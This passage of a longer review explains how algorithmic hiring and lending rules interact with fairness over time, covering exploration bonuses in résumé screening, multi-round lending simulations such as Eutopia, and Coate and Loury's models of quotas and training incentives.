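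SELLF earned a reward of 1,246, against about 1,625 to 1,630 for the others. Since each lender starts with 1,000, this appears to mean about 60 per cent less profit. Exploration can't explain all of the difference, because an existing fairness algorithm that could see every outcome earned only 1,157. The theory behind SELLF requires that anyone the bank might refuse had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. A version that refused everyone with less than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance broke this condition, but it still kept the gap to 0.05 and earned 1,326.

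### Three ways to choose whom to interview

Exploration means accepting some people in order to learn about them. The most detailed study of it in hiring is *Hiring as Exploration*, by Li, Raymond and Bergman. The latest version (2025) analyses 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95 per cent of applicants on their written applications, and the company hired about 10 per cent of the people it interviewed. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants and under 5 per cent of hires.

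The models predict whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if the company interviewed her. They start from the 2,617 interviews of 2016 and 2017. They then choose among the 39,947 people who applied from January 2018 onwards, selecting as many as the recruiters did. The two versions of the paper cover three models between them:

- The static model never changes after its initial training.
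- The retrained model adds the outcomes of its own picks to its training data after every 100 applicants, which makes it a close relative of RRM on accepted data.
- The exploring model also retrains on its own picks, but it adds a bonus to the score of anyone whose features are unusual in the training data.

The bonus comes from a standard method for bandit problems called the upper confidence bound. An applicant with features x scores

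predicted chance + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)),

where x̄ holds the average features and V measures how much the features vary across the training data. The weight of 1.96 makes the score roughly the top of a 95 per cent confidence interval, so the model ranks people by how good they might plausibly be.

If membership of a minority were the only feature, and the minority made up 10 per cent of the 2,617 past interviews, its members would receive a bonus of about 11 percentage points and everyone else about 1. Four times as much data would halve both bonuses. The real bonus depends on education, work history and many other features, and on average it was only slightly larger for Black and Hispanic applicants. In the three-person example, the neglected group has a predicted chance of zero but a bonus of 0.82 even before weighting, so the firm interviews people from that group and can discover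 its mistake.

The latest version has no results for the static model, so the table includes Li and colleagues' 2021 results, which came from a somewhat different set of models. Hiring yield is the share of selected people whom the company would hire. This share is an estimate for the models.

| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share, 2021 | Hiring yield, 2021 | Black or Hispanic share, 2025 | Hiring yield, 2025 |
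|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 10% | 9.4% | 10% |
| Static model | 2% | 24% | not reported | not reported |
| Retrained model | 5% | 35% | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24% | 33% | 24.3% | 27% |

All the models appear to choose better candidates than the recruiters did, by the company's own standard. The static model selected the fewest Black and Hispanic candidates, and retraining recovered part of the loss while raising the yield, so retraining did not cause the fall. Compared with the recruiters, the retrained model still selected only about half as many of these candidates, and the exploring model selected more than twice as many. The choice of model mattered less for women. In the 2025 version, their share rose from 34 per cent under the recruiters to 41 per cent with the retrained model and 38 per cent with the exploring one.

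### Estimating the outcomes of people nobody interviewed

The yields in the table depend on people the company never interviewed, so estimating the yields raises the same selective labels problem as training the models. Li and colleagues approach it in three ways.

The simplest approach is to look only at applicants who were interviewed. Among them, those with high model scores were much more likely to get the job. For comparison, the researchers trained another model to predict whom recruiters would pick. Applicants it scored highly were no more likely to be hired. When the exploring model and the recruiter model each selected the top half, the company had hired about 17 per cent of the people selected only by the exploring model and 6 per cent of those selected only by the recruiter model. This comparison could be unfair to recruiters, though, because they may be good at rejecting hopeless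 applicants before the interview.

The yields are estimated by inverse propensity weighting. If applicants with certain features had a 2 per cent chance of an interview, each one who got an interview represents 50 similar applicants. The method works only if recruiters did not select on anything missing from the data. This is fairly plausible here, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that the researchers did not. They did see some extra detail, such as the name of an applicant's university, when the data record only its rank.

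The researchers were able to check this assumption because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters had useful private information, the few applicants that strict recruiters chose should have done better in interviews than the many that lenient recruiters chose, but they did not.

The third approach also uses the random assignment, this time to study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. The company hired an estimated 8.5 per cent of those the exploring model scored above the median and 6.3 per cent of the rest. For the retrained model, the figures were 8.5 and 5.6 per cent. Both differences are about the size of their standard errors, so chance could easily explain them. The evidence on race and ethnicity is clearer for the retrained model. Of its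 high-scoring borderline applicants, 4.5 per cent were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9 per cent of its low-scoring ones.

Being hired is also an imperfect measure of an applicant's quality. If interviewers are biased against a group, exploration will only add more of their biased decisions to the data. The company's performance ratings offer a partial check, but they cover only 180 of the hired workers in the analysis. The workers recruiters would have been most eager to interview were, if anything, less likely to earn a top rating.

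### How much the exploring model learned

Li and colleagues ran their models on past records, so a model could learn the outcome for an applicant it selected only if a recruiter had also chosen that person. Suppose the exploring model selects 50 theatre graduates, of whom the company had interviewed five. The model learns from only those five, so its estimates for theatre graduates stay uncertain and it keeps giving them a large bonus. In live use, it would learn from all 50 and the bonus would shrink faster. The Black and Hispanic share of 24.3 per cent could therefore be higher than a live system would sustain.

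The share showed no clear decline over the 16 months of the test, but the researchers also found no evidence that either model learned anything during that time. The real applications therefore show that an exploring model can select a more diverse group with little apparent loss of quality, but they do not show exploration finding and correcting a mistake.

Li and colleagues ran a simulation in which they gradually raised the quality of Black applicants during 2018 until the company would hire all of them, and kept everyone else's quality the same. At first the exploring model selected more Black applicants because of the bonus. As they succeeded, its predictions for them rose too, and by the end it selected almost nobody else. The retrained model eventually learned the change as well, but much more slowly, because it selected so few Black applicants to begin with. When the researchers instead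 lowered the quality of a minority group, the exploring model sharply cut the number it selected, so exploration does not guarantee a group a share of the places.

A quota guarantees each group a share of interviews, but the version in the paper performed poorly. It required the retrained model's picks to match the make-up of the applicant pool, and its estimated yield was about 10 per cent, no better than the recruiters'. This may be largely because the researchers enforced the quota within every batch of 100 applicants. With only about six interviews per batch, the model had to select roughly one Black or Hispanic candidate each time, regardless of who had applied. A quota over a longer period would leave more room to choose.

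### Who bears the cost of exploration

In the 2025 estimates, the exploring model's yield is 5 percentage points below the retrained model's, which would mean about 114 fewer hires over the 2,275 interviews in the test period. The estimates are noisy, and by the end of the period the two models performed about equally well. The lower yield hurts the company, since each unsuccessful interview takes skilled employees away from other work. Applicants who get an exploratory interview give up some time for a chance at a job.

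Exploration also takes interviews away from other applicants, because the number of interviews is fixed, and which groups lose them depends on which features count as unusual. Compared with the recruiters' choices, the exploring model reduced the Asian share of those selected from 57 to 43 per cent and left the white share almost unchanged. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the model, the Asian share rose to 63 per cent and the white share fell to 23 per cent. Without these details, many Asian applicants stood out for their less common education and work histories, so they received larger exploration bonuses. Black and Hispanic candidates still made up 14 per cent of those selected, more than under the recruiters.

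Exploration in lending can hurt the people it selects. In Liu and colleagues' model, a loan to someone just below the bank's break-even point raises the borrower's credit score on average, but a loan to someone much less likely to repay lowers it. This is a reason to explore just below the cut-off. However, the bank explores because it does not know how likely people are to repay, and if it explores only near the cut-off, it will learn little about applicants far below it.

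A bank that considers only the total loss from exploration may also place it on the wrong people. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, prove that policies which minimise this total divide the loss among groups as unfairly as possible, using the most disadvantaged groups for exploration when they can. They also derive policies that share the loss fairly and give up little overall performance, and illustrate them with doses of the blood thinner warfarin for patients of different races and ages. A lender could try something similar by limiting the expected losses from exploratory loans in each group. The limit would protect borrowers in a group the bank has mostly refused, but it would also slow the bank's discovery of good borrowers among them.

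## Many rounds of lending in simulation

Liu and colleagues' lending model covers only one round. Real borrowers apply again, and their scores and savings then depend partly on how lenders treated them before. A fairness rule that does little harm in one round could therefore do a lot of harm over a hundred. Researchers simulate these rounds because nobody can test competing rules on the same borrowers for decades.

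### Equal opportunity over a hundred steps

*Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, extends the one-round model to many rounds. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes the simulation software. At each step, one applicant asks the bank for a loan, and repayment or default changes her score as in the one-round model. She may apply again later with the new score. Group 2 starts with lower scores than group 1.

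One simulated bank maximises profit. Another does the same while keeping equal opportunity at every step, which sometimes requires a lower cut-off for group 2. More of that group's borrowers then default, and the credit gap between the groups grows wider than under the first bank. In Liu and colleagues' one-round test on FICO scores, the two rules had similar effects on Black borrowers' mean score. Over many rounds, though, the damage can build up. If defaults push group 2's good borrowers down the scale, the bank has to lower its cut-off again to accept the same share of them.

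However, group 2 also gets many more loans from the equal-opportunity bank. Srinivasan therefore thinks one could argue that either bank is better for the group, depending on whether welfare means credit scores or access to loans. Both measures are flawed, because a loan that ends in default still counts as access, and a bank can protect a group's average score by refusing to lend to its members.

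A lender can also satisfy equal opportunity at every step but violate it over the whole period. Suppose a bank accepts 80 per cent of the applicants who would repay in both groups in one year, and 50 per cent in the next. If group 1 has 100 such applicants each year, and group 2 has 50 in the first year and 100 in the second, the bank accepts 65 per cent of them in group 1 over the two years but only 60 per cent in group 2. Later work on the same lending problem, such as *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024), calculates this rate over the whole run and reports it alongside total loans and the distance between the groups' score distributions.

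### A market where wealth brings more applications

D'Amour and colleagues keep the pool of applicants fixed. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, let lending change who applies. Their simulator, Eutopia, contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, each with a level of wealth, a loan size and a fixed chance of default. A single lender faces them repeatedly:

1. Some people apply, and the lender approves or refuses each one.
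2. Approved borrowers repay or default. The lender earns 18 per cent of a repaid loan and loses the whole of a defaulted one.
3. A borrower who repays gains 17 per cent of the loan in wealth. Default and refusal both leave wealth unchanged.
4. Each group's wealth and recent approvals determine how many of its members apply next.

A typical loan of $30,000, if repaid, earns the lender $5,400 and the borrower $5,100. The lender breaks even when the chance of default is 0.18/1.18, or 15.3 per cent. The chance of default ranges from 5 to 25 per cent in both groups, so lending to everyone is barely profitable, and the lender makes its profit on the safer half of each group.

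The application rate of group g at time t is

λ_g = f(μ_g) + 0.3 Σ e^(−2(t − tⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the group's past approvals, at times tⱼ. This is a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. The base rate f depends on the group's average wealth μ_g relative to the average μ̄ across both groups:

f(μ_g) = 4 × max(0.5, 2(1 + 2(μ_g/μ̄ − 1))).

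When the groups have equal wealth, each has a base rate of 8 applications per unit of time. If women's average wealth is 20 per cent below μ̄ and men's is 20 per cent above it, the rates are 4.8 and 11.2. Women's rate can fall no lower than 2, and men's can approach 24. An approval adds only about a tenth of an application from the borrower's group before its effect fades, so the feedback loop operates mainly through relative wealth.

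In a simulation by Palit and colleagues, men start $13,200 richer than women on average. If the lender approves everyone, men's wealth grows ten times as fast as women's and the gap reaches $3.26 million. If the lender instead uses a credit scorer that it fits once, using wealth and gender, and never retrains, it approves men far more often, and their wealth grows more than 50 times as fast as women's.

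### Learning with and without the response

Palit and colleagues then train lenders by reinforcement learning, comparing two methods. An ordinary policy-gradient learner treats the population's behaviour as given, much as retraining does. Performative policy gradient also accounts for the effect of the lender's policy on the population, as Izzo and colleagues' performative gradient descent does, and so aims for the performative optimum. Most other performative reinforcement-learning algorithms aim for a stable policy. To calculate the market's response, the performative learner runs a simplified copy of the simulator alongside the full one and traces how a small change in approvals alters later wealth and applications. A real lender has no such copy and would have to estimate the response.

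Each lender maximises profit plus a weighted fairness term. The term uses each group's approval rate among creditworthy applicants to measure equal opportunity, or each group's average wealth to measure equality of outcome. It can penalise the gap between the two groups, reward the worse-off group's figure, or reward the sum of both groups' figures. The weight normally rises while the lender misses a fairness target and falls once the lender meets it.

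"Creditworthy" has an odd meaning here. It refers to people with a high predicted income at the start, not to people who would repay.

Each lender trains for 1,000 episodes of 200 steps, then keeps learning while deployed for another 3,000. Wealth accumulates throughout deployment. Palit and colleagues repeat every experiment ten times with different random seeds.

### Equal approval rates and unequal wealth

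The table shows the performative learner's results. Wealth gaps are in thousands of dollars, with the standard deviation across the ten runs. Profit is relative to that of a performative learner that ignores fairness.

| Fairness term | Profit | Final wealth gap | Loans per man / woman | Men / women who never get a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,181 ± 110, men ahead | not reported | not reported |
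| Equal opportunity, gap | 99% | 1,087 ± 332, men ahead | 318 / 80 | 24% / 21% |
| Equal opportunity, worse-off group | 90% | 208 ± 1,329, men ahead | 231 / 191 | 26% / 15% |
| Equal opportunity, sum | 90% | 535 ± 1,187, men ahead | 265 / 152 | 25% / 17% |
| Wealth, gap, fixed weight | 65% | 46.5 ± 82, men ahead | 174 / 161 | 1% / 1% |
| Wealth, gap, adjusting weight | 17% | 72 ± 298, men ahead | 243 / 227 | 0% / 0% |
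| Wealth, worse-off group | 17% | 3,082 ± 27, women ahead | 80 / 790 | 0% / 0% |
| Wealth, sum | 63% | 1,956 ± 1,013, women ahead | 71 / 512 | 6% / 0% |

Under equal opportunity with a gap penalty, the lender behaves almost like one that ignores fairness. It meets its target so early that the weight on fairness drops to nearly zero within 40 episodes and mostly stays there. A stricter target would hardly have helped, because the lender already approves 65 per cent of applications from each group. The groups differ in how many applications they file, 5.8 million for men and 1.5 million for women. The share of women who get a loan in a given episode peaks early and then falls to 1.8 per cent, while the share of men rises to 12 per cent.

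Palit and colleagues call this representation disparity, but women in Eutopia apply less because their group has fallen behind in wealth, not because the lender serves them worse when they apply. A rule about approval rates does not narrow that wealth gap.

Penalising the wealth gap itself works much better, since the penalty returns whenever the gap reopens. With the fixed weight, the lender approves 59 per cent of men's applications and 58 per cent of women's, and both groups keep applying at similar rates. The published gaps and growth ratios imply that women's average wealth grows by about $740,000, compared with $320,000 under pure profit-seeking, while men's grows by about $770,000, compared with $1.49 million. These gains matter as much as the gap, because a lender that refused everyone would keep the gap at $13,200 without making anyone richer.

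The lender earns about two-thirds of the profit that the same learner earns when it ignores fairness, and a little over half of what the lender could earn if it knew every applicant's chance of default.

The other two wealth objectives reverse the disparity. Early in deployment, the fairness term outweighs profit and the lender favours women, who overtake men in wealth. Being richer, women then apply more, so the loop that had favoured men now favours them. Under the objective that rewards the worse-off group's wealth, the lender now has a reason to help men and ends up approving nearly everyone, but few men apply, so they get 80 loans each while women get 790. Rewarding the sum of the groups' wealth gives the lender no reason to restore the balance, because the sum does not depend on which group holds the wealth.

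### Runs that end in opposite places

Palit and colleagues calculate each wealth gap from group averages over all ten runs, so a run in which men finish ahead can cancel one in which women do. For the wealth-gap penalty with an adjusting weight, this method gives a gap of 72, but the average size of the gap within a run is 252.

The average gap of 535 for equal opportunity with the sum may not be typical of any single run. In nine of the ten runs, between 14 and 21 per cent of women never got a loan, while in the other run every woman got one. If men finished about 930 ahead in each of the nine runs and women finished 3,000 ahead in the other, the average gap would be 537 and the standard deviation about 1,180, almost exactly the reported figures. The gap of 208 for the worse-off-group version is at least as unreliable.

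The result of 46.5 is more convincing. Its standard deviation is larger than the gap, so women probably finished ahead in some runs. But if the runs were normally distributed around that average, the typical gap within a run would be only about 75, which is small compared with the wealth both groups gain.

Part of this lender's profit advantage may come from how Palit and colleagues set its weight on fairness. They fixed the weight at 1.87, the level at which the adjusting weights for the two gap objectives had crossed during training. A lender with the same objective but an adjusting weight earned only 17 per cent of the profit-seeker's profit. The researchers did not try fixed weights on the other objectives.

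The sensitivity tests used only the adjusting weight. Halving the effects of approvals and repaid loans reduced the average gap within a run from 252 to 96. Doubling them raised it to 1,201, with a standard deviation of 1,193, because the lender controlled the gap in some runs and lost control in others. Halving or doubling the initial wealth gap also widened the final one, to 497 and 673 respectively. These averages varied so much between runs that they indicate little more than the direction of the change.

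### Whether anticipating the response was necessary

Palit and colleagues conclude that a lender has to anticipate the population's response to achieve lasting equity. In their main comparison, the ordinary learner does far worse than the one that anticipates this response. Under five of the six objectives, it approves nearly everyone, makes about 1.1 million in the simulator's profit units, and leaves men more than $3 million wealthier than women. Under the sixth, which penalizes the wealth gap, it lends too little to men, and women's wealth grows five times as fast as men's.

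But soft actor-critic, another ordinary learner that does not account for the population's response, did well on the same wealth-gap objective. It finished with a gap of 8 and a profit of 5.26 million, compared with 46.5 and 4.91 million for the performative learner with the fixed weight. Palit and colleagues leave soft actor-critic out of the main comparison because it settles on nearly the same cut-off under four of the six objectives, and so hardly responds to changes in the objective. This is a fair reason to doubt that it would balance the groups in another market, but its result still counts against the claim that balancing them in this one requires anticipating the population's response.

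The comparison of profits is even weaker evidence. Under equal opportunity, soft actor-critic earned about 7.0 million, close to the 7.5 million earned by the performative learner trained to maximize profit. The ordinary policy-gradient learner earned so little because it failed to refuse risky applicants, and refusing them doesn't require predicting who will apply next.

A profit-seeking lender in Eutopia gains little by anticipating how its approvals affect later applications. Each approval leads to about a tenth of an extra application, and an application is worth roughly $1,000 to a selective lender. That extra $100 per approval would raise the highest default chance worth accepting from about 15.3 per cent to 15.5. Changes in relative wealth mostly move applications from one group to the other, and affect the total only once a group reaches the minimum rate.

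The performative learner does not plan for the whole run either. It discounts rewards by 1 per cent per step, so profit at the end of a 200-step episode counts about 13 per cent as much as profit at the start, while the wealth gaps develop over 600,000 steps. The penalty can control the gap without such planning because it responds to whichever group is currently ahead.

### Assumptions behind the result

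Palit and colleagues present Eutopia as a place to compare algorithms and do not offer it as a forecast of any credit market. Several of its assumptions favour their conclusion:

- Default never reduces a borrower's wealth. Even the riskiest applicants, with a 25 per cent chance of default, gain $3,825 on average from a $30,000 loan.
- Each person's chance of default is fixed. Palit and colleagues rank people by initial wealth within their own group and assign the same range of default chances to both groups, so men and women are equally risky by construction. Equal approval rates would cost a lender more if the groups differed in risk, as they do in the FICO data.
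- They chose the link between wealth and applications and did not estimate it from real applicants. It also has a side effect: because no group's rate can fall below the minimum, a very unequal population sends in more applications in total than an equal one.
- The people come from the UCI Adult dataset, which records income and demographic details but no loans. A person's initial "wealth" is a rescaled estimate of her chance of earning more than $50,000 a year.
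- The lender sees repayment only after approving a loan, but the formula for its training reward uses every applicant's true chance of default. This spares it most of the selective labels problem.

Eutopia differs from the earlier lending simulations in what it assumes about default. Palit and colleagues say that equal opportunity reproduces the delayed harm that Liu and colleagues found, but the cause is nearly the opposite. In the earlier models, a fairness rule hurts a disadvantaged group by giving it too many loans that end in default, whereas women in Eutopia fall behind because they get too few loans. Even if scores changed as Liu and colleagues assume, a loan would lower an applicant's expected score only if the chance of default were above one third, and no applicant in Eutopia is that risky. A regulator who relied on Eutopia would encourage more lending to the poorer group, while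 one who relied on D'Amour and colleagues might worry about lending that group too much.

Judging fairness by lending decisions alone can also mislead because those decisions leave out people who have stopped applying. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate applicants who opt out after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how lenders treat their peers. Without a fairness rule, lending seemed to become fairer over time because disadvantaged applicants had stopped applying.

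### When fairness also pays the lender

As Valdrighi and colleagues found for a single round, lending slightly below break-even can benefit both the bank and its borrowers. The conditions under which fairness is profitable for the lender depend on whether it tries to help whichever group is worse off or to narrow the gap between groups.

If the lender pursues fairness by helping the worse-off group, giving fairness more weight never lowers any group's acceptance rate. Ignoring fairness then leaves the lender itself worse off, as long as it gains from lending to the disadvantaged group slightly below break-even. If the lender instead pursues fairness by narrowing the gap between the groups, it may also refuse more of the advantaged group. For fairness to benefit the lender in this case, its gain on the disadvantaged group must also exceed its loss on the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged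 group must not overtake the advantaged one.

In Eutopia, fairness in later wealth costs the lender about a third of its profit, while in Valdrighi and colleagues' model the lender gains. The results differ largely because Valdrighi and colleagues assume that borrowers who repay become less likely to default on later loans, whereas in Eutopia repayment doesn't change a borrower's risk of default.

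The simulations also differ on when one group overtakes the other. Valdrighi and colleagues need to rule this out only when the lender is narrowing the gap. In Eutopia, the lender that rewards the worse-off group's wealth produces the largest reversal, while the gap penalty prevents one. Valdrighi and colleagues assume that everyone applies again, so a lender can always reach a group that has fallen behind. In Eutopia, approving every man who applies is not enough to reach men as a group if hardly any apply. A rule that works after one round can therefore fail over many, at least if falling behind keeps people from applying.

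Valdrighi and colleagues share the concern that a measure of decisions can improve for bad reasons. One of their measures counts people who would have repaid a loan but were refused one. If refusal damages people's finances more than default would, a lender can lower this count by refusing more people, because some of them will no longer be likely to repay in the next round and so will drop out of the count.

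### Equal gains or equal wealth

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, also judge a policy by what happens to people afterwards. They add up each person's gains in qualification, such as a better credit score, over all rounds, and compare the averages for the two groups:

C = E[Σ g(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)] for one group − E[Σ g(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)] for the other,

where xₜ is the person's state in round t and g is the gain from one round to the next. A policy has qualification gain parity if C is zero. To train one, they subtract a fixed multiple of C² from the lender's objective, which resembles the fixed-weight penalty in Eutopia.

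Lear and Zhang split C into a direct effect of decisions, a delayed effect through people's later states, and a part that comes only from the environment. They use this split to examine whether fairness over time conflicts with fairness in each decision. They conclude that fairness over time need not conflict with benefit fairness, a standard of immediate fairness under which people who would gain equally from a positive decision have an equal chance of getting one, whatever their group.

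Eutopia partly supports this. The lender with the fixed penalty on the wealth gap ends up approving men and women at almost identical rates, although its objective does not reward equal approval rates. However, equal approval rates do not guarantee equal wealth. The equal-opportunity lender also has equal approval rates, but men end up more than $1 million wealthier.

Lear and Zhang assume that a person's next state depends on her current state, her group and the lender's decision, and that this rule is the same under every lending policy. Palit and colleagues object to this kind of model because it leaves out how people decide whether to apply. A group that has stopped applying generates no new data, so a lender could not learn from its own records how that group would respond to a better policy.

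The two approaches also have different goals. Qualification gain parity would hold if men and women each gained $740,000, even though men would keep their initial $13,200 lead. Palit and colleagues penalise the wealth gap itself, so their lender has a reason to favour women until the gap is gone.

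## Hiring rules that shape whether workers invest in skills

In the lending simulations, people's scores and wealth change after the lender's decision. A hiring rule can also affect people years before they apply, because they decide whether to train partly by looking at who gets jobs. Coate and Loury (1993) modeled this effect in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* Employers who doubt a group's skills give its members few good jobs, so the members have little reason to acquire those skills, and the doubts turn out to be correct. Statistical discrimination, which means judging a worker by her group when her own ability is hard to observe, can arise in this model between groups that start out identical.

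### Hiring as retraining

Employers in the model see a worker's group and a noisy test score, but not whether she is qualified. They gain from giving the better job to a qualified worker and lose from giving it to an unqualified one. All workers want the job, which is worth w to them. Employers set a minimum score s for each group, and they set it lower if they believe a larger share q of the group is qualified.

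Let T(s) be the chance that a qualified worker reaches the minimum score, and F(s) the chance that an unqualified one does. Training raises a worker's chance of getting the job by T(s) − F(s), so she trains if this gain times w is at least her training cost. If G(c) is the share of the group with costs of c or less, employers who update their beliefs to match what they find follow the rule

qₜ₊₁ = G(w[T(sₜ) − F(sₜ)]),

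where sₜ is the best minimum score for the belief qₜ. This is repeated risk minimisation in all but name, and a belief that reproduces itself is a performatively stable model. Workers gain little from training if the minimum score is very high or very low, since trained and untrained workers then fare almost equally.

In a constructed example with a pass-or-fail test, the loop can end in two different places. Qualified workers pass 80 per cent of the time and unqualified workers 30 per cent. Employers hire a worker who passes if her chance of being qualified is at least 0.6. Training costs are spread evenly across workers from 0 to 1, and a job is worth 1 to each worker.

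If employers hire everyone who passes, training raises a worker's chance of a job by 0.5, so half the workers train. About 73 per cent of those who pass are then qualified, which justifies hiring them. If employers hire nobody, training is worthless and nobody trains, which justifies hiring nobody. The belief that divides the two cases solves

0.8q / (0.8q + 0.3(1 − q)) = 0.6,

which gives q = 0.36.

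| Initial belief about the group | Employers' rule | Share who train | Next belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Hire nobody | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | Hire those who pass | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | Hire everyone | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the employer is too confident. When its belief is above 84 per cent, even workers who fail the test seem worth hiring, so nobody needs to train and the belief collapses.

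The end points at 50 per cent and zero are both stable, since employers whose belief starts slightly away from either one return to it. At 36 per cent, a tiny change in belief moves the share of qualified workers by 50 points, which violates the sensitivity condition in the convergence theorem. Retraining still settles, but the end point depends on the starting belief. Two identical groups, one believed to be 40 per cent qualified and the other 30 per cent, end up at 50 per cent and zero respectively. Employers and workers are both worse off at zero, where nobody gets a job.

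When nobody in a group trains and employers expect this, an employer that interviewed a few members would find its belief confirmed. In the earlier example of résumé screening by retrained models, the firm wrongly expected nobody in a group to succeed, so a few interviews could reveal its mistake. A small employer could not get workers to train by changing its own hiring rule either, because they decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet. Coate and Loury note that a single employer who hired the whole group and understood how its standards affected training could experiment with different standards.

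Aiming for the most accurate model would make matters worse. The test misjudges a quarter of the workers when half of them are trained, but if nobody is trained, an employer who predicts that everyone is unqualified makes no errors. If loss means classification error, the performative optimum is therefore the outcome in which nobody is hired, although an employer that counted profit would prefer the one in which half the workers are trained.

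### Quotas, subsidies and the incentive to train

Coate and Loury ask whether a temporary quota could break such a loop by requiring employers to give the better job to the same share of each group.

In the constructed example, employers believe that half of group W is qualified and that nobody in group B is. Group B makes up 10 per cent of workers. Employers hire 55 per cent of W, so the quota requires them to hire 55 per cent of B. The cheapest way to comply is to keep the rule for W and hire everyone in B who passes the test, plus some who fail. Training then becomes worthwhile for some members of B, and the qualified share of B rises from zero to 32, 42 and 46 per cent in successive rounds, on its way to 50. The government could lift the quota after two rounds, because employers would by then hire members of B who pass the test even without it.

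A quota can also hold a group back. If the job is worth 1.6 instead of 1, 80 per cent of group W trains, and employers hire 70 per cent of each group. Group B's qualified share then rises only to 60 per cent and stays there. Employers still believe B's members are less likely to be qualified, so they meet the quota by hiring a quarter of the B members who fail the test, which reduces the benefit of training. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. If the quota were lifted, employers would hire only those who pass, and B's qualified share would rise to 80 per cent.

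In a different example, some test results are unclear, and a quota can leave a group less skilled than before. Suppose, with numbers that meet the example's conditions, that trained workers pass the test 70 per cent of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Untrained workers get an unclear result 20 per cent of the time and otherwise fail. The job is worth 0.9 to a worker, and an unqualified worker costs employers three times what a qualified one earns them. Employers accept unclear results from a group they believe to be at least 67 per cent qualified. If they accept them, 72 per cent of the group trains, and if they don't, 63 per cent does, so the employers' belief is confirmed either way. Suppose a group at 63 per cent makes up 5 per cent of workers, and a quota is imposed to help it. Employers comply by promoting many of its members who fail the test, and the group's qualified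 share falls to 28 per cent. Lifting the quota would return it to 63 per cent.

Quotas cannot cause this problem if raising the standard always reduces the share of a group that gets the job, even after more of its members train to meet it. As a rough guide, Coate and Loury suggest this condition holds when the test is not very informative, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even with the best incentives.

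Paying workers a bonus for reaching the better job is usually safer, because it makes training more attractive at any standard. In the example with unclear results, a bonus of 0.06 for the group at 63 per cent would raise its qualified share above 67 per cent. Employers would begin accepting unclear results from its members, and the share would stay at 72 per cent after the bonus ended. Paying employers to promote the group's members is riskier, because it lowers the standard, much as a quota does.

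But neither a bonus for workers nor a payment to employers works if employers hire nobody from the group, as at the zero point in the pass-or-fail example. Workers ignore a bonus they have no chance of getting. A payment to employers has no effect if it is smaller than the loss on an unqualified worker, and if it is larger, employers hire everyone and nobody trains. Coate and Loury conclude that in this case a quota seems to be the only way to make progress.

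### One rule for both groups

*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) turned the model into a machine-learning problem, in which an institution refits a classifier with many features as people respond to it. If some classifier can identify every qualified person without error, there is only one equilibrium in which anyone is qualified, and in it everyone trains if their training costs less than the job is worth. In the pass-or-fail example, a perfect test would lead everyone to train, so the trap depends on errors in the test.

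With an imperfect classifier, fitting a separate rule to each group can keep a group unqualified if it starts that way. Suppose again that half of group W is qualified and nobody in group B is. Separate rules keep B at zero. A single rule depends on the average across both groups, which is 45 per cent if B makes up a tenth of workers. That is above 36 per cent, so employers hire everyone who passes, and half of B trains in the next round. But if B makes up half of all workers, the average is 25 per cent, employers hire nobody, and W falls to zero as well. The single rule leads workers in B to train only if B is at most 28 per cent of the workforce.

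Coate and Loury also considered requiring employers to ignore group membership but thought the rule would be unenforceable, because a regulator would have to see everything the employer saw. This objection is weaker when a model makes the decision from recorded inputs, although other inputs can still act as proxies for group membership.

Liu, Wilson and colleagues found that subsidising training raises the disadvantaged group's qualification rate at equilibrium, whether or not a perfect classifier exists. They distinguish this from subsidising test preparation, which can improve people's features without making them better qualified.

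### A temporary constraint on entry-level hiring

*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) proposes a quota that applies only to a worker's first job. Workers enter a temporary labour market and later move to a permanent one. Firms in the temporary market must hire the same share of each group, while those in the permanent market are free to hire based on past performance.

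The result depends on several assumptions about workers and firms:

- Ability has the same distribution in both groups.
- Education costs a worker more if her group has a poor reputation, meaning that a smaller share of its members has recently done well at work.
- Firms in the temporary market see exactly how much each worker has invested in education. More investment makes her more likely to be qualified.
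- Firms in the permanent market hire only workers whose records are consistent with steady high effort.

Hu and Chen conclude that, under the quota, the groups' reputations converge to the same level wherever they start. As a group's reputation improves, education becomes cheaper for its next generation, which improves the group's reputation further. The quota gradually stops affecting firms' choices, because they would hire equal shares without it.

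Ignoring group membership does not have this effect. If education costs one group more, a single cut-off admits fewer of its members, and its reputation may stay low. In the pass-or-fail example, by contrast, both groups have the same training costs, and a single rule can raise the smaller group's reputation.

Hu and Chen's quota also avoids the patronising equilibrium. In Coate and Loury's model, an untrained worker may get the job by luck or because the employer has to fill a quota. Firms in Hu and Chen's model can see who has invested in education, so a worker who does not reach her group's cut-off is not hired. Workers who are hired must still perform well to win a permanent job. The quota would be less reliable if firms could observe education only through a noisy test.

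The proof uses the same fixed-point theorem as the proof that retraining converges. Hu and Chen show that a gap in qualifications between the groups produces a smaller gap in performance. The proof also requires that a gap in reputation produce a gap in qualifications that is no larger, which they assert without deriving it from the assumptions about costs. If a 10-point gap in qualifications caused a 3-point gap in performance, but each point of difference in reputation caused a 4-point gap in qualifications, the next generation's gap in qualifications would be 12 points. The quota therefore works only if education responds weakly enough to reputation, and nobody has estimated that response for this model.

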